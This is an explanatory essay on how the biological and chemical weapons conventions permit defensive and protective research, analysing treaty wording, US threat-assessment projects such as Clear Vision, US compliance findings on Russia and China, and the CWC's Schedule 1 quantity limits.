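# Defensive and protective research exceptions in the biological and chemical weapons conventions

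## What the two conventions ban and what they leave lawful

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), nearly all states have given up disease and poison as weapons. Neither treaty bans the substances themselves, so a member may lawfully keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, or a small amount of nerve agent to test a gas mask. Governments deliberately included these exceptions for defensive and protective work, and for good reasons, but a state that wants weapons can also use them to hide a weapons program.

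### The two treaties

Before the two conventions, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Goldblat's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997) points out that states remained free to develop, produce and stockpile them. States also attached reservations to the protocol, and the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) describes the result as little more than a ban on first use.

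Attempts to outlaw both kinds of weapon together failed in the 1950s and 1960s. Britain and a few other Western countries then proposed dealing with biological weapons first. In November 1969 the United States renounced its own biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the following February it did the same for toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. It limited its military programmes to defensive research and development, and kept small quantities for that work when it destroyed its stockpile. The defensive exception is therefore older than the treaty, since the United States, one of the chief powers in the negotiations, entered them having already said it would keep a defensive programme.

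The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 189 member states in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the convention but not ratified it. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified it.

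Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or holding germs or toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The article does not list research or use among the forbidden activities, but members later declared at their review conferences that it covers use.

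The chemical treaty opened for signature two decades later, on 13 January 1993. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a November 2026 report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Article I bans the use of chemical weapons outright, along with their development, production, stockpiling and transfer, and any military preparation to use them. Members must also destroy the chemical weapons they own and the factories that made them. These rules depend on the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, which the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative reprints in *CWC Text Excerpts*. It covers "toxic chemicals and their precursors" (the ingredients used to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The exception applies only as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with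 such purposes". Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release the chemicals also count as weapons, even if they are stored separately.

The two bans look similar on paper but differ greatly in enforcement. The CWC created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to which members declare their relevant sites and chemicals. The World Federation of United Nations Associations' *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that inspectors visit military and industrial sites to check these declarations, carry out a "challenge" inspection when one member demands it of another, and investigate alleged attacks. NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, records 70,493 tonnes of declared weapons in the most dangerous category alone and 97 declared production facilities in 14 countries. OPCW staff made 2,053 inspections to monitor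 the destruction of the chemical agents.

The BWC has no equivalent. Its only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a small office in Geneva. Members agreed in 2022 to enlarge it from three people to four, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The staff run meetings and collect the annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, that members have agreed to exchange. The most reports submitted in a year is 113, so many members send none. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

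Negotiators tried to add inspections to the BWC, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States blocked the draft protocol. A working group has been discussing the matter again since 2023. According to CBW Events' daily report *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the group had five working days left in its mandate in August 2026. Delegates were still settling the wording on what verification discussions might cover, which is some way short of agreeing to inspections.

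### Judging a substance by its purpose

Both treaties define their weapons by what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Whether a state may have a substance depends on the state's purpose for holding it and on whether the type and amount fit that purpose, not on the substance's name.

Chlorine is the standard example of a chemical whose status under the CWC depends on its intended use. On 22 April 1915 German forces released about 160 tonnes of it against Allied lines near Ypres in Belgium, an attack that *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), treats as the beginning of modern chemical warfare. Industry uses more than 55 million tonnes a year, according to The Trench's 2018 post *What is a chemical weapon?*. Chlorine that a waterworks buys to disinfect drinking water is not a chemical weapon under the CWC, but the same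 cylinder is one if a unit intends to gas a town with it.

A stated purpose is not enough, because any ministry can call any stockpile protective. The second half of the test therefore requires that what a state holds be consistent with that purpose, which OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the "principle of consistency". A laboratory that tests detectors can use small samples of an agent, but its work would be a poor explanation for a stockpile of tonnes.

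The Trench stresses that the chemical treaty treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits. The BWC's phrase about "justification" suggests the same approach. In principle, then, the holder needs a permitted reason, and an accuser does not have to prove hostile intent. In practice, this requirement is weaker under the BWC. Goldblat notes that the members have never agreed how much of an agent a given purpose requires, and that nobody has to declare what they hold or what they do with it.

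### Why not a list?

A list of banned substances long enough to be safe would shut down a good deal of ordinary industry and medicine. It would have to include chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War and which chemical companies need for commercial products. It would also have to include botulinum toxin, which is among the most poisonous substances known and which doctors inject in tiny doses to treat muscle spasms. A list would still be easier to apply than a ban based on intention, because an inspector can't identify an intention by testing a sample.

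A list would also miss anything its drafters had not thought of. The CWC's own lists, three "schedules" of chemicals, include only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Yet the misuse of any toxin breaks the treaty, as OPCW (2023) confirms, because the general purpose criterion also covers chemicals outside the schedules. In October 2026 the British government told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine, a toxin first found in the skin of a South American frog, to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Russia rejects the accusation. Epibatidine is not in the schedules, but using it to poison someone would still break the treaty.

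Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look first. Schedule 1 holds the chemicals with the highest weapons risk and little or no civilian use, under the tightest limits; Schedules 2 and 3 hold chemicals with progressively more commercial importance. The treaty's annex, reproduced in OPCW (2019), states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Trench observed in 2018 that Russia tended to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion, including in its arguments about chlorine. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, which makes this emphasis attractive to an accused state.

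The BWC has no schedules. It covers any microbe or toxin "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already applies to organisms that nobody has yet engineered. The drawback is that inspectors, which the BWC does not have, would have no short list of agents to start from.

### Why states kept room for defence

The most obvious reason for the protective exception is that treaty members need to test their defences. Researchers can confirm that a detector responds to a nerve agent, or that a filter stops it, only by exposing the device to the agent or something very similar. Vaccine developers need the organism, or parts of it, for the same reason. Researchers can use harmless substitutes for much of this work, but someone has to show that the substitutes behave like the actual agent or organism. A treaty that banned all possession would therefore prevent its members from fully testing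 their defences.

States would want those defences because the bans might fail. Eight states are still outside the BWC, and members can cheat. The Soviet Union, one of the BWC's three depositary governments, stated that it had no biological weapons, but Goldblat records that this was untrue. A treaty between states also doesn't bind groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also been working on biological weapons. The US Office of Justice Programs, in a summary of World Health Organization guidance, says that authorities prepare because of the scale of harm such an attack could do to civilians.

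Under both treaties, members also promise to help any member that is attacked or threatened with attack. Article VII of the BWC lets a state endangered by a violation ask the others for help. The promise is useful only if some members have vaccines, masks and detectors to send, and know that these work.

Goldblat reports that delegates clarified the terms of the exception during the BWC negotiations. "Prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks and clothing, air and water filters, detection and warning devices, and decontamination equipment. Neither word permits a state to keep biological agents in order to retaliate, or to deter an enemy by threatening retaliation. A state therefore cannot claim under the BWC that it holds biological weapons for defence, as a nuclear power can claim about its nuclear weapons.

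The CWC has a similar exception for purposes directly related to protection. It also allows two kinds of activity that have no counterpart in the biological treaty. The first is military use that does not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as the use of a poisonous rocket fuel. The second is law enforcement, including the use of riot control agents such as tear gas. Police may use these agents domestically, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare.

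| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful work (medicine, industry, research) | Lawful | Lawful |
| Protective work | Lawful | Lawful |
| Military use that does not rely on toxicity | No separate exception | Lawful |
| Law enforcement | No separate exception | Lawful, including domestic riot control |
| Cap on quantities | No figure; the amount must have a justification | No general figure; the amount must fit the purpose, with strict limits for Schedule 1 |
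| Inspection | None; annual declarations, and complaints to the Security Council | OPCW inspectors |

Toxins fall under both conventions because they are chemicals that come from living things. A state that keeps a toxin must comply with both.

### When the two kinds of work look alike

The table gives a clear enough answer for much of what governments do with dangerous substances. A chlorine plant is lawful, a warehouse of shells filled with nerve agent is not, and an inspector with access can tell them apart. Protective work is harder to classify because a laboratory can't find out what a mask must stop without learning how an agent behaves in the air and how much of it does harm, and an attacker needs to know the same things. Goldblat concedes that defensive preparations may at certain stages be indistinguishable from offensive ones.

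Biology makes this worse because a state can develop a warfare agent inside an ordinary research facility and then quickly produce it in quantity. A small stock today is therefore a poor guide to what the state could have in a few months. The necessary equipment is also widespread. According to NTI, one reason there is no verification system is that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons. Counting material works reasonably well for some other kinds of arms control, but it isn't practical here.

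The test therefore depends mostly on purpose, which outsiders cannot see. Goldblat writes that hostile intentions "cannot be verified". If permitted and forbidden work use the same organisms, rooms and people, and differ only in the reason a government gives, it is unclear how much the exception restrains a government that is prepared to lie.

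## How the biological convention judges a defensive purpose

The BWC has no inspectors, so any restraint it puts on a government that claims a defensive purpose has to come from the wording of Article I. The article is a single sentence with two numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 1, on germs and toxins, contains an exception for protective work, but paragraph 2, on weapons and delivery equipment, does not. Much of the legal argument about American biodefence since 2001 has been about that difference.

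### Types, quantities and justification

Paragraph 1 covers agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protection or another peaceful purpose. It makes more sense to read this as requiring a justification for both the type and the quantity than as banning an agent only when both lack one. Under the second reading, a state could keep tonnes of any germ that vaccine researchers also use, and the rule would be almost worthless. Anthrax bacteria are a justified type because laboratories need them to test anthrax vaccines, so any dispute will be about the amount. A microbe altered to defeat every known vaccine might not be a justified type, in which case even a single vial would be unlawful.

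The convention also requires a "justification" for what a state holds, so a government that sincerely plans only defence is still in breach if it has more of an agent than its defensive work could use. An outsider with enough access could check this, at least roughly, without knowing the government's intentions.

Article I sets no numerical limit on quantities, and it is hard to see what limit would have worked. A factory making vaccine for thousands of people has to grow the organism in bulk, and Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) that its equipment could readily be switched to mass-producing an agent for weapons. Any limit high enough to allow vaccine production would therefore be too high to hamper a weapons programme. The chemical convention's negotiators did later set a limit for Schedule 1 chemicals. Organisms, unlike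 chemicals, reproduce, so a biological laboratory that is under its limit when its stocks are measured can be well over it soon afterwards.

The convention gives no one the job of deciding what is justified. The government that holds the agent decides first, on the advice of its own lawyers and often in secret. Other governments form their own opinions from intelligence and from whatever the holder has declared. They can argue their case through consultations or complaints to the Security Council, but neither procedure provides a judge. The United States, the most frequent accuser, long avoided even these procedures. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, a mid-2000s study by Leitenberg, records that the United States had by then counted thirteen countries with offensive programmes and named nine of them. It had never used the convention's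 procedures against any of them or published its evidence.

### No protective exception for weapons

Paragraph 2 forbids "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that are "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Enemark rests his reading on the word "designed". If the drafters had written "intended", a government could defend keeping such a weapon by saying it meant no harm. "Designed" refers to how somebody engineered the object, which a later owner's good intentions do not change. His example is a rifle, which remains a device for firing bullets even if its owner only stirs paint with it. On this view, a member may not keep a biological bomb even in a government museum.

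James Leonard, the ambassador who led the original American negotiations, has similarly said that the negotiators never meant to make delivery devices lawful for defence, because any country could then have built the components of an entire weapon and called them defensive. The treaty's preamble, reprinted by NTI, supports his account. In it, the members declare that they are determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons. A group of non-governmental organisations took the same position in a draft code of conduct for biodefence, which they gave to delegates at the November 2002 review conference.

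The reading is strong, but purpose still matters, because the words "for hostile purposes" in paragraph 2 describe what the object is designed to do. This sensibly leaves room for ordinary research. A chamber in which scientists expose vaccinated animals to airborne bacteria is lawful because, although it uses a biological agent, nobody designed it to attack people.

Copies of enemy weapons are harder to judge. Suppose engineers reproduce a foreign bomblet (one of the small bombs that a larger weapon scatters) to measure what it does. The copy has every feature that the original designers gave it for war, yet the engineers can say that they designed a test article. They can also point to the word "such" in paragraph 2, which refers to the agents in paragraph 1 that have no peaceful justification. A bomblet that only ever holds harmless bacteria never uses any of those agents. The obvious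 answer is that paragraph 2 concerns what a device is designed to use, not what it has held so far. That answer seems better, and Leonard's account favours it, but no court or conference of members has ever ruled on the point.

### How research fell out of the text

Article I does not mention research. Its verbs apply to physical things, and a calculation or a set of test results is neither an agent nor a weapon. Scientists at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for example, built computer models of cities and simulated smallpox attacks on them, which helped officials compare mass vaccination with more targeted vaccination. James Smith, who worked on the project, told the *Washington Post* in 2005 that in the wrong hands the simulations would be "a terrorist recipe for doing something terrible". Enemark nonetheless concludes that the modelling broke no international law.

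Britain wanted the treaty to cover research. The draft it presented on 10 July 1969 would have obliged members "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents and weapons. An earlier British working paper, which Leitenberg quotes, was more ambitious and proposed giving civilian medical or health authorities access to any research that might attract allegations. It would also have opened this research to international investigation if required, and to public scrutiny as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed. American and Soviet diplomats drafted the text that states eventually accepted, and they left research out.

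The British clause would probably not have settled much by itself, because "aimed at production" is one more test of purpose, and a scientist who studies how an agent spreads can always say her aim is a better mask. The working paper's access provisions would have mattered more, since they would have let outsiders into the laboratories doing the doubtful work.

The omission suited American policy. On 25 November 1969, four months after the British draft, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, issued National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), which set out what the American renunciation of biological weapons would mean in practice. The memorandum confined the country's biological programmes to "research and development for defensive purposes", such as immunisation and safety measures. This did not preclude "research into the offensive aspects" of biological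 agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". Leitenberg observes that, for the United States, this removed the question of whether a given piece of research was offensive or defensive, because the policy allowed both.

The wording of NSDM 35 is narrower than the use officials later made of it. It permits research *and development* for defence, but only *research* into offensive aspects, so on its face it does not authorise anyone to develop a weapon. The staff study behind the decision was looser, accepting that even a purely defensive programme "would require some offensive R&D". It distinguished defensive from offensive programmes by their emphasis. A defensive programme would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, and an offensive one on mass production and on turning agents into standard weapons.

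A difference of emphasis may be visible across a whole national programme, but it is very hard to see in one laboratory. When Leitenberg studied the matter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1970, he concluded that one could perhaps tell offensive from defensive research, but that judging any single experiment depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country doing it. He admits that this conclusion is circular and so loses much of its value.

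American officials have since drawn the line between defensive and offensive research in several places. In December 1975 Brent Scowcroft, then the national security adviser, authorised "vulnerability studies" under the convention, without expressly approving new pathogens or new ways of making weapons. In May 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, told a Senate committee that the BWC prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. In January 2002 the Defense Department stated that the government had "ceased all offensive biological research in November 1969", although NSDM 35 had not ordered that.

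The legal scholar Richard Falk complained in 1984 that only intent separated defensive from offensive research, and that this both invited and concealed abuse. Tom Dashiell, who was helping to administer the Pentagon's biodefence build-up, replied that a better definition "would be extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop". Both men had a point, but the lack of a definition is more awkward than Dashiell allowed, because Article I forbids *development* of weapons and states have never agreed where research stops and development starts. Leitenberg writes that nobody has answered the questions that follow from this, such as how many tests a state may run if it may build one munition for defensive testing, or how much agent it may make if a small amount is allowed.

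### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in the *New York Times* that the United States had been carrying out secret projects of this kind. Specialists call this threat assessment research, in which researchers make or study an agent or device as an attacker might, to learn what defence is needed against it. The reporters described three projects, and according to Enemark, their article and the book that followed it appeared to be the only public source on any of them. The United States had not mentioned any of the three in its annual declarations to other BWC members.

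The Central Intelligence Agency sponsored Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000 to learn how well a Soviet germ bomblet would perform. Battelle, a large non-profit research contractor in Ohio, built bomblets to the Soviet design, filled them with harmless stand-ins for the real agent, and tested how they fell and how reliably they spread their contents.

In 1999 and 2000, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Project Bacchus to test whether a terrorist could build an anthrax plant from equipment sold on the open market without any government noticing. The team built a working plant and produced two pounds of harmless bacteria in it.

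The Defense Intelligence Agency started Project Jefferson in early 2001. In 1997, Russian scientists had described a strain of anthrax bacteria in the journal *Vaccine* that killed hamsters even when they had been given Russia's standard vaccine. American officials planned to reproduce the strain to find out what would protect people against it. They limited the amount to a gram or less.

Clear Vision is the hardest of the three to defend. Before the tests began, some of the government's legal experts argued that the work was lawful as long as nobody intended to use the bomblets offensively. Other officials answered that a weapon exists to do harm: "A bomb was a bomb was a bomb." The second group had the better case under the wording of paragraph 2, because Soviet engineers had designed the bomblet for war and the Americans had copied it for that reason. Enemark suggests that American domestic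 law may have misled the first group. A 1990 statute criminalizes biological weapons, but its definition excludes any agent, toxin *or delivery system* held for protective or other peaceful purposes. Congress had in effect extended the exception in paragraph 1 to the devices in paragraph 2. That may protect an American scientist from prosecution at home, but it cannot change the United States' obligations under the convention.

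Paragraph 1 poses no difficulty for Bacchus, because the bacteria were harmless and the quantity was modest. Enemark suggests that the plant itself may have been equipment "designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes", and he calls its legality "at best questionable". This seems a stretch, because paragraph 2 refers to equipment that *uses* an agent and lists it alongside weapons and means of delivery, while a fermenter makes an agent without delivering it. The reporters noted that the same plant, with anthrax spores in its fermenters, could have produced enough for a deadly attack. Article I does not forbid a state to have that capacity, which any vaccine manufacturer also has.

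Jefferson falls entirely under paragraph 1, and the question is whether this type of microbe can be justified. A critic can argue that a microbe distinguished by its ability to overcome a vaccine has no peaceful use in any quantity. A defender can reply that someone else had already made this one and published the result, so reproducing a tiny amount was a reasonable way to prepare for a known danger. Enemark thinks the defender's reading is probably the fairer one, but adds that some doubt must remain whenever an organisation with military links makes anthrax harder to treat.

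Supporters of all three projects can argue that a country cannot defend itself against an agent without knowing, for instance, which drugs and vaccines the agent resists. Enemark accepts that the ethical case may be strong where the threat is specific, and asks whether officials could in good conscience do less than they were able to. Under the treaty, however, a need for knowledge matters only in paragraph 1, where it can count as a "justification". The drafters made no exception for it in paragraph 2, though the need may have been just as real for Clear Vision as for Jefferson.

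The argument also weakens as the threat becomes more speculative. After anthrax posted to American offices killed five people in the autumn of 2001, federal spending on biodefence rose from $414 million in the 2001 financial year to $7.6 billion in 2005. Part of the money went to a new centre for studying biological threats at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2004 its deputy director, George Korch, listed its tasks in a presentation as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark remarks that the same list would describe an offensive programme. He compares it with a 2005 State Department report, which assessed that China kept elements of an offensive capability and cited Chinese military scientists' published studies of airborne bacteria and viruses.

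By then, US government-sponsored scientists had also altered viruses in ways no known adversary had tried. The historian of science Susan Wright objected that a state cannot reasonably justify developing an engineered strain of cowpox, for example, without evidence that such a strain poses a threat. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, warned of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an enemy would solve a technical problem the way the analyst would. There are endless ways to alter a microbe, so defence planners could keep inventing threats and then countering them. Enemark describes the result as an arms race that the United States would be running with itself.

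A drawback of Wright's test is that the first evidence of a new weapon may be an attack with it. But the test fits the words of paragraph 1 better than the alternative, because if an imagined threat were enough to justify making an agent, any agent could be justified. Tucker wanted the American president to renounce the creation of more dangerous microbes for threat assessment and to urge other countries to do the same. Researchers could also work more on drugs and vaccines that are effective against many agents, which would reduce the need to guess what an enemy might build.

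### One vaccine test, varied

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry wants to know whether its anthrax vaccine protects soldiers who breathe in the bacteria. A military laboratory keeps enough bacteria for the experiment, exposes vaccinated animals to them in a sealed chamber, lists the work in its annual declaration and publishes the results. All of this is lawful under both paragraphs, because the type and amount of bacteria fit the purpose and the chamber is not designed for hostile use.

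If the laboratory grows a hundred times more bacteria than the experiment could use, the type is still justified but the quantity is not, and paragraph 1 makes the surplus unlawful. The ministry may reply that it is about to manufacture vaccine for the whole army. The larger amount may be reasonable if the ministry can show a production line, vaccine orders and trained staff, but the explanation fails if it can show none of these. The treaty doesn't require it to show anything, so in practice other governments will go on disagreeing.

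If the ministry used the original amount but classified the experiment and left it out of the declaration, its position under Article I would not change, because the article contains no rule on secrecy. The annual declarations are a political commitment, and omitting an experiment from them does not make it unlawful to hold the agent. But the state loses the easiest way to show that its purpose is protective, and other states will tend to judge it by what its laboratory could do. Openness does not always prevent suspicion, though. The Chinese aerosol studies that worried the State Department in 2005 had appeared in open scientific journals.

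The scientists might next decide to test the vaccine against a strain of the bacteria that resists it. If they copy a strain that a rival has already made, and make very little, their case is roughly the same as Project Jefferson, and they have a respectable argument that the work is lawful. If they invent a strain because a rival might one day think of it, the legality of the work is disputed, and Wright considers it unlawful in any quantity.

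Finally, a ministry official objects that a laboratory chamber is not a realistic test and asks for a bomblet. Once engineers build a working bomblet that holds live anthrax bacteria, the ministry has a biological weapon, and the experiment's protective purpose no longer justifies it. Using harmless bacteria instead would remove the immediate danger but raise the same dispute as Clear Vision. The wording and drafting history of paragraph 2 would still weigh against the ministry, even if it had built only one bomblet and been open about the whole project.

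### American findings on Russia and China

Each year the State Department reports to Congress on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. These reports are the most detailed regular attempt by any government to apply Article I to particular cases, though the State Department is an interested party. The April 2025 edition, State Department (2025), covers 2024 and defines a biological warfare programme as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents "for use or potential use as a weapon". Research and tests of dispersal devices count only if they are also for use as a weapon. The definition therefore depends on what a country's leaders intend. Under it, Clear Vision was not a weapons programme because nobody planned to use the bomblets, although the test in paragraph 2 of Article I is how a device is designed.

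The State Department assesses without qualification that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention, and that the Soviet programme "was absorbed, not dismantled". The evidence it cites in public is mainly about Russia's facilities and secrecy. Russia has spent millions of dollars renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. In its annual declarations, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research and has never revealed its military biological sites. Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old Soviet programme.

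Russia answers with the protective exception. It insists that it is modernising the laboratories to develop defences against biological weapons, according to Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, a reprint of Richard Stone's 2025 article for *Science*. Satellite pictures of the site show a large building programme, including a high-containment laboratory. The pictures cannot establish whether the purpose is defensive, because scientists need such a laboratory to study dangerous viruses for either purpose, and the test in paragraph 1 depends on the types and quantities of agents inside it. The American report does not name any agent that Russia holds today or give any quantity. Andrew Weber, who once ran American programmes to dismantle Soviet weapons facilities, told Stone that there was "no uncertainty" in the assessment and that the public version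 showed only a small part of a large body of intelligence. He may well be right, but governments without access to that intelligence have to take the conclusion on trust.

Others have some reason for caution when the United States judges the purpose of a country's research. In May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, announced that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then explained that Cuba had the capacity to conduct such research. Leitenberg comments that one could say the same of every country in Europe. Two years later Bolton conceded that the reporting on Cuba came from sources of "questionable access, reliability, and motivation". The case against Russia is much stronger and includes an admitted Soviet programme, but in both cases the United States asked others to accept its judgement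 about purpose without showing them the evidence.

The State Department is more openly unsure about Iran. It suspects that Iran keeps its legitimate medical and defensive research in a state that would let it produce weapons agents if its leaders gave the order, but it does not know whether they have decided to maintain that option. It also admits that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted work from work the convention would prohibit.

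The dispute with China concerns marine toxins. Puffer fish and blue-ringed octopuses carry some of the deadliest toxins, many of which have no antidote. In 2019 American defence officials asked their Chinese counterparts about experiments with marine neurotoxins, which attack the nervous system, in Chinese military laboratories. A former official told Stone that earlier talks on such subjects had gone well, but that this time the Chinese side responded with what he called disinformation, including the claim that the United States was running biological weapons programmes. China then broke off the talks. The Washington Times (2021) reported that in 2020 Chinese officials failed to appear at a video meeting on compliance, citing technical problems, and that this was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused such a discussion. The same year Chinese officials accused the US Army of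 having released the COVID-19 virus in Asia, which Washington denied.

The State Department first made its concern about marine toxins public in April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* quotes the department's reference to "possible development of toxins for military purposes". In its report a year later, the department worded its main finding more mildly, writing that China had "previously engaged" in worrying activities, including "research of toxins for potential military purposes". The change is large under Article I, which lists development but not research among the forbidden acts. It would be unwise to draw much from this change, however, because the same report also states that Chinese military medical institutions carried out toxin "research and development" during 2024. The Washington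 Times (2025) described the work as continuing.

The known facts about the Chinese work fit either a defensive or an offensive purpose. The State Department reports that Chinese institutes "identify, test, and characterize" families of potent toxins. A laboratory looking for an antidote would have to do the same, and the lack of antidotes is a good reason to look for one, though it is also a good reason for an attacker to be interested. The institutes must hold some toxin to study it, so paragraph 1 applies and China must justify the amount. The American report gives no amounts, however, and China has not included the work in its annual declarations. China has submitted those declarations every year since 1989 but has never acknowledged in them the offensive programme that the United States believes it ran from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s.

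China rejects any suggestion that it is less than fully committed to the ban. Its foreign ministry writes in a position statement updated in April 2026 that the country has "consistently stood for the complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of all weapons of mass destruction. With direct talks broken off, the United States pursued its complaint in November 2024 at the annual conference of the CWC, which also covers toxins, by raising China's interest in toxins and drug-based agents.

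## How the chemical convention limits protective work

The CWC also permits defensive work with poisons, but for the most dangerous chemicals it sets limits in kilograms and litres, which OPCW inspectors check. A government would have great difficulty hiding an arsenal within those limits, but much less difficulty hiding the small amount needed to kill a few people.

### Peaceful, protective and other military purposes

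Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) gives each member the right to make, keep and use toxic chemicals for any purpose the treaty does not prohibit. Article II(9) lists four categories of these purposes, the last of which is law enforcement.

Paragraph (a) permits industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes. This covers pesticides, but also some chemicals that most people would think of only as weapons. For example, doctors have treated certain cancers with a nitrogen mustard that is on Schedule 1, the CWC's most restricted list.

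Paragraph (b), in the text reprinted by NTI, permits purposes "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons. This covers both a fire brigade preparing for a leak at a chemical works and an army preparing for a gas attack. The BWC has no equivalent of the word "directly". A laboratory that measures how long nerve agent takes to soak through glove fabric is clearly doing protective work. A study of how long the agent keeps in storage would have a weaker connection to protection, though the laboratory's director could argue that soldiers need to know whether an enemy's old stocks are still dangerous. Critics of such a study could cite the word "directly", but the treaty doesn't define it, so the wording alone doesn't settle whether the study is permitted.

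As under the BWC, a state cannot justify a stock kept to deter an enemy as protective, because Article I bans chemical weapons "under any circumstances". Paragraph (b) also does not cover munitions, since the exception for permitted purposes applies only to the chemicals. A government that copied a foreign gas shell to study it would therefore face much the same objection as the Americans did over Clear Vision.

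Paragraph (c) permits military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel and smoke screens. Although white phosphorus is poisonous, the CWC allows armies to fire white phosphorus shells to make smoke that hides troops. A commander who fired the same shells to poison soldiers in a bunker with the fumes would be using a chemical weapon.

### The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and blister agents, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. When members consider adding a chemical to the schedule, they ask whether it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, whether it closely resembles a chemical already listed, and whether it is the last ingredient needed to make one. The criteria in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* also include whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes.

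The limits are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Part VI first narrows the acceptable purposes for Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. These chemicals therefore cannot be used as industrial solvents, as rocket fuel or for law enforcement.

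A state may have only the types and amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals that it can justify for one of the four purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in any year, counting what it makes, imports and takes from old weapons stocks. Without the annual limit, a state could run a much larger production line and stay within the law by using up or exporting its tonne several times a year.

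One tonne is the limit for the whole country, and few protective programmes could justify holding close to that much. A state that needs 2 kg a year to test its masks and detectors but keeps 500 kg has broken the rule on justified quantities, even though it is well under the limit.

Part VI also restricts where a state may make these chemicals.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Most it may make in a year | Declarations and inspections |
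|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Up to the national limit of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities, with no limit on their number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg at each | Yes, if above 100 g |
| Small laboratories, with no limit on their number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g at each | No |

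At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Operators may not set up the production lines to run continuously. These limits make the facility a poor place to start mass production if the government decides to leave the treaty or cheat on it, and inspectors can easily check vessel sizes. The limits do not by themselves keep output below a tonne, since staff can empty and refill the vessels.

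The convention restricts small-scale production more tightly for defence ministries than for universities. A university chemist may make up to 100 grams of nerve agent a year for research without the state having to declare it, but a military chemist who makes a single gram to test a mask must do so at one of the state's two permitted protective sites, both open to inspection. The difference makes sense, because a small amount of nerve agent is more worrying in a military programme than in a cancer laboratory. But it also gives a dishonest government a reason to call its protective work "research". Ten laboratories making 90 grams each could produce 900 grams a year without any declaration.

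Finally, Part VI allows a member to send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on to a third state. Both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. Only shipments of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use are exempt from the 30-day notice period. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, according to OPCW (2025). Both the sender and the receiver reported that 28 of these took place, while only the receiver reported the other one.

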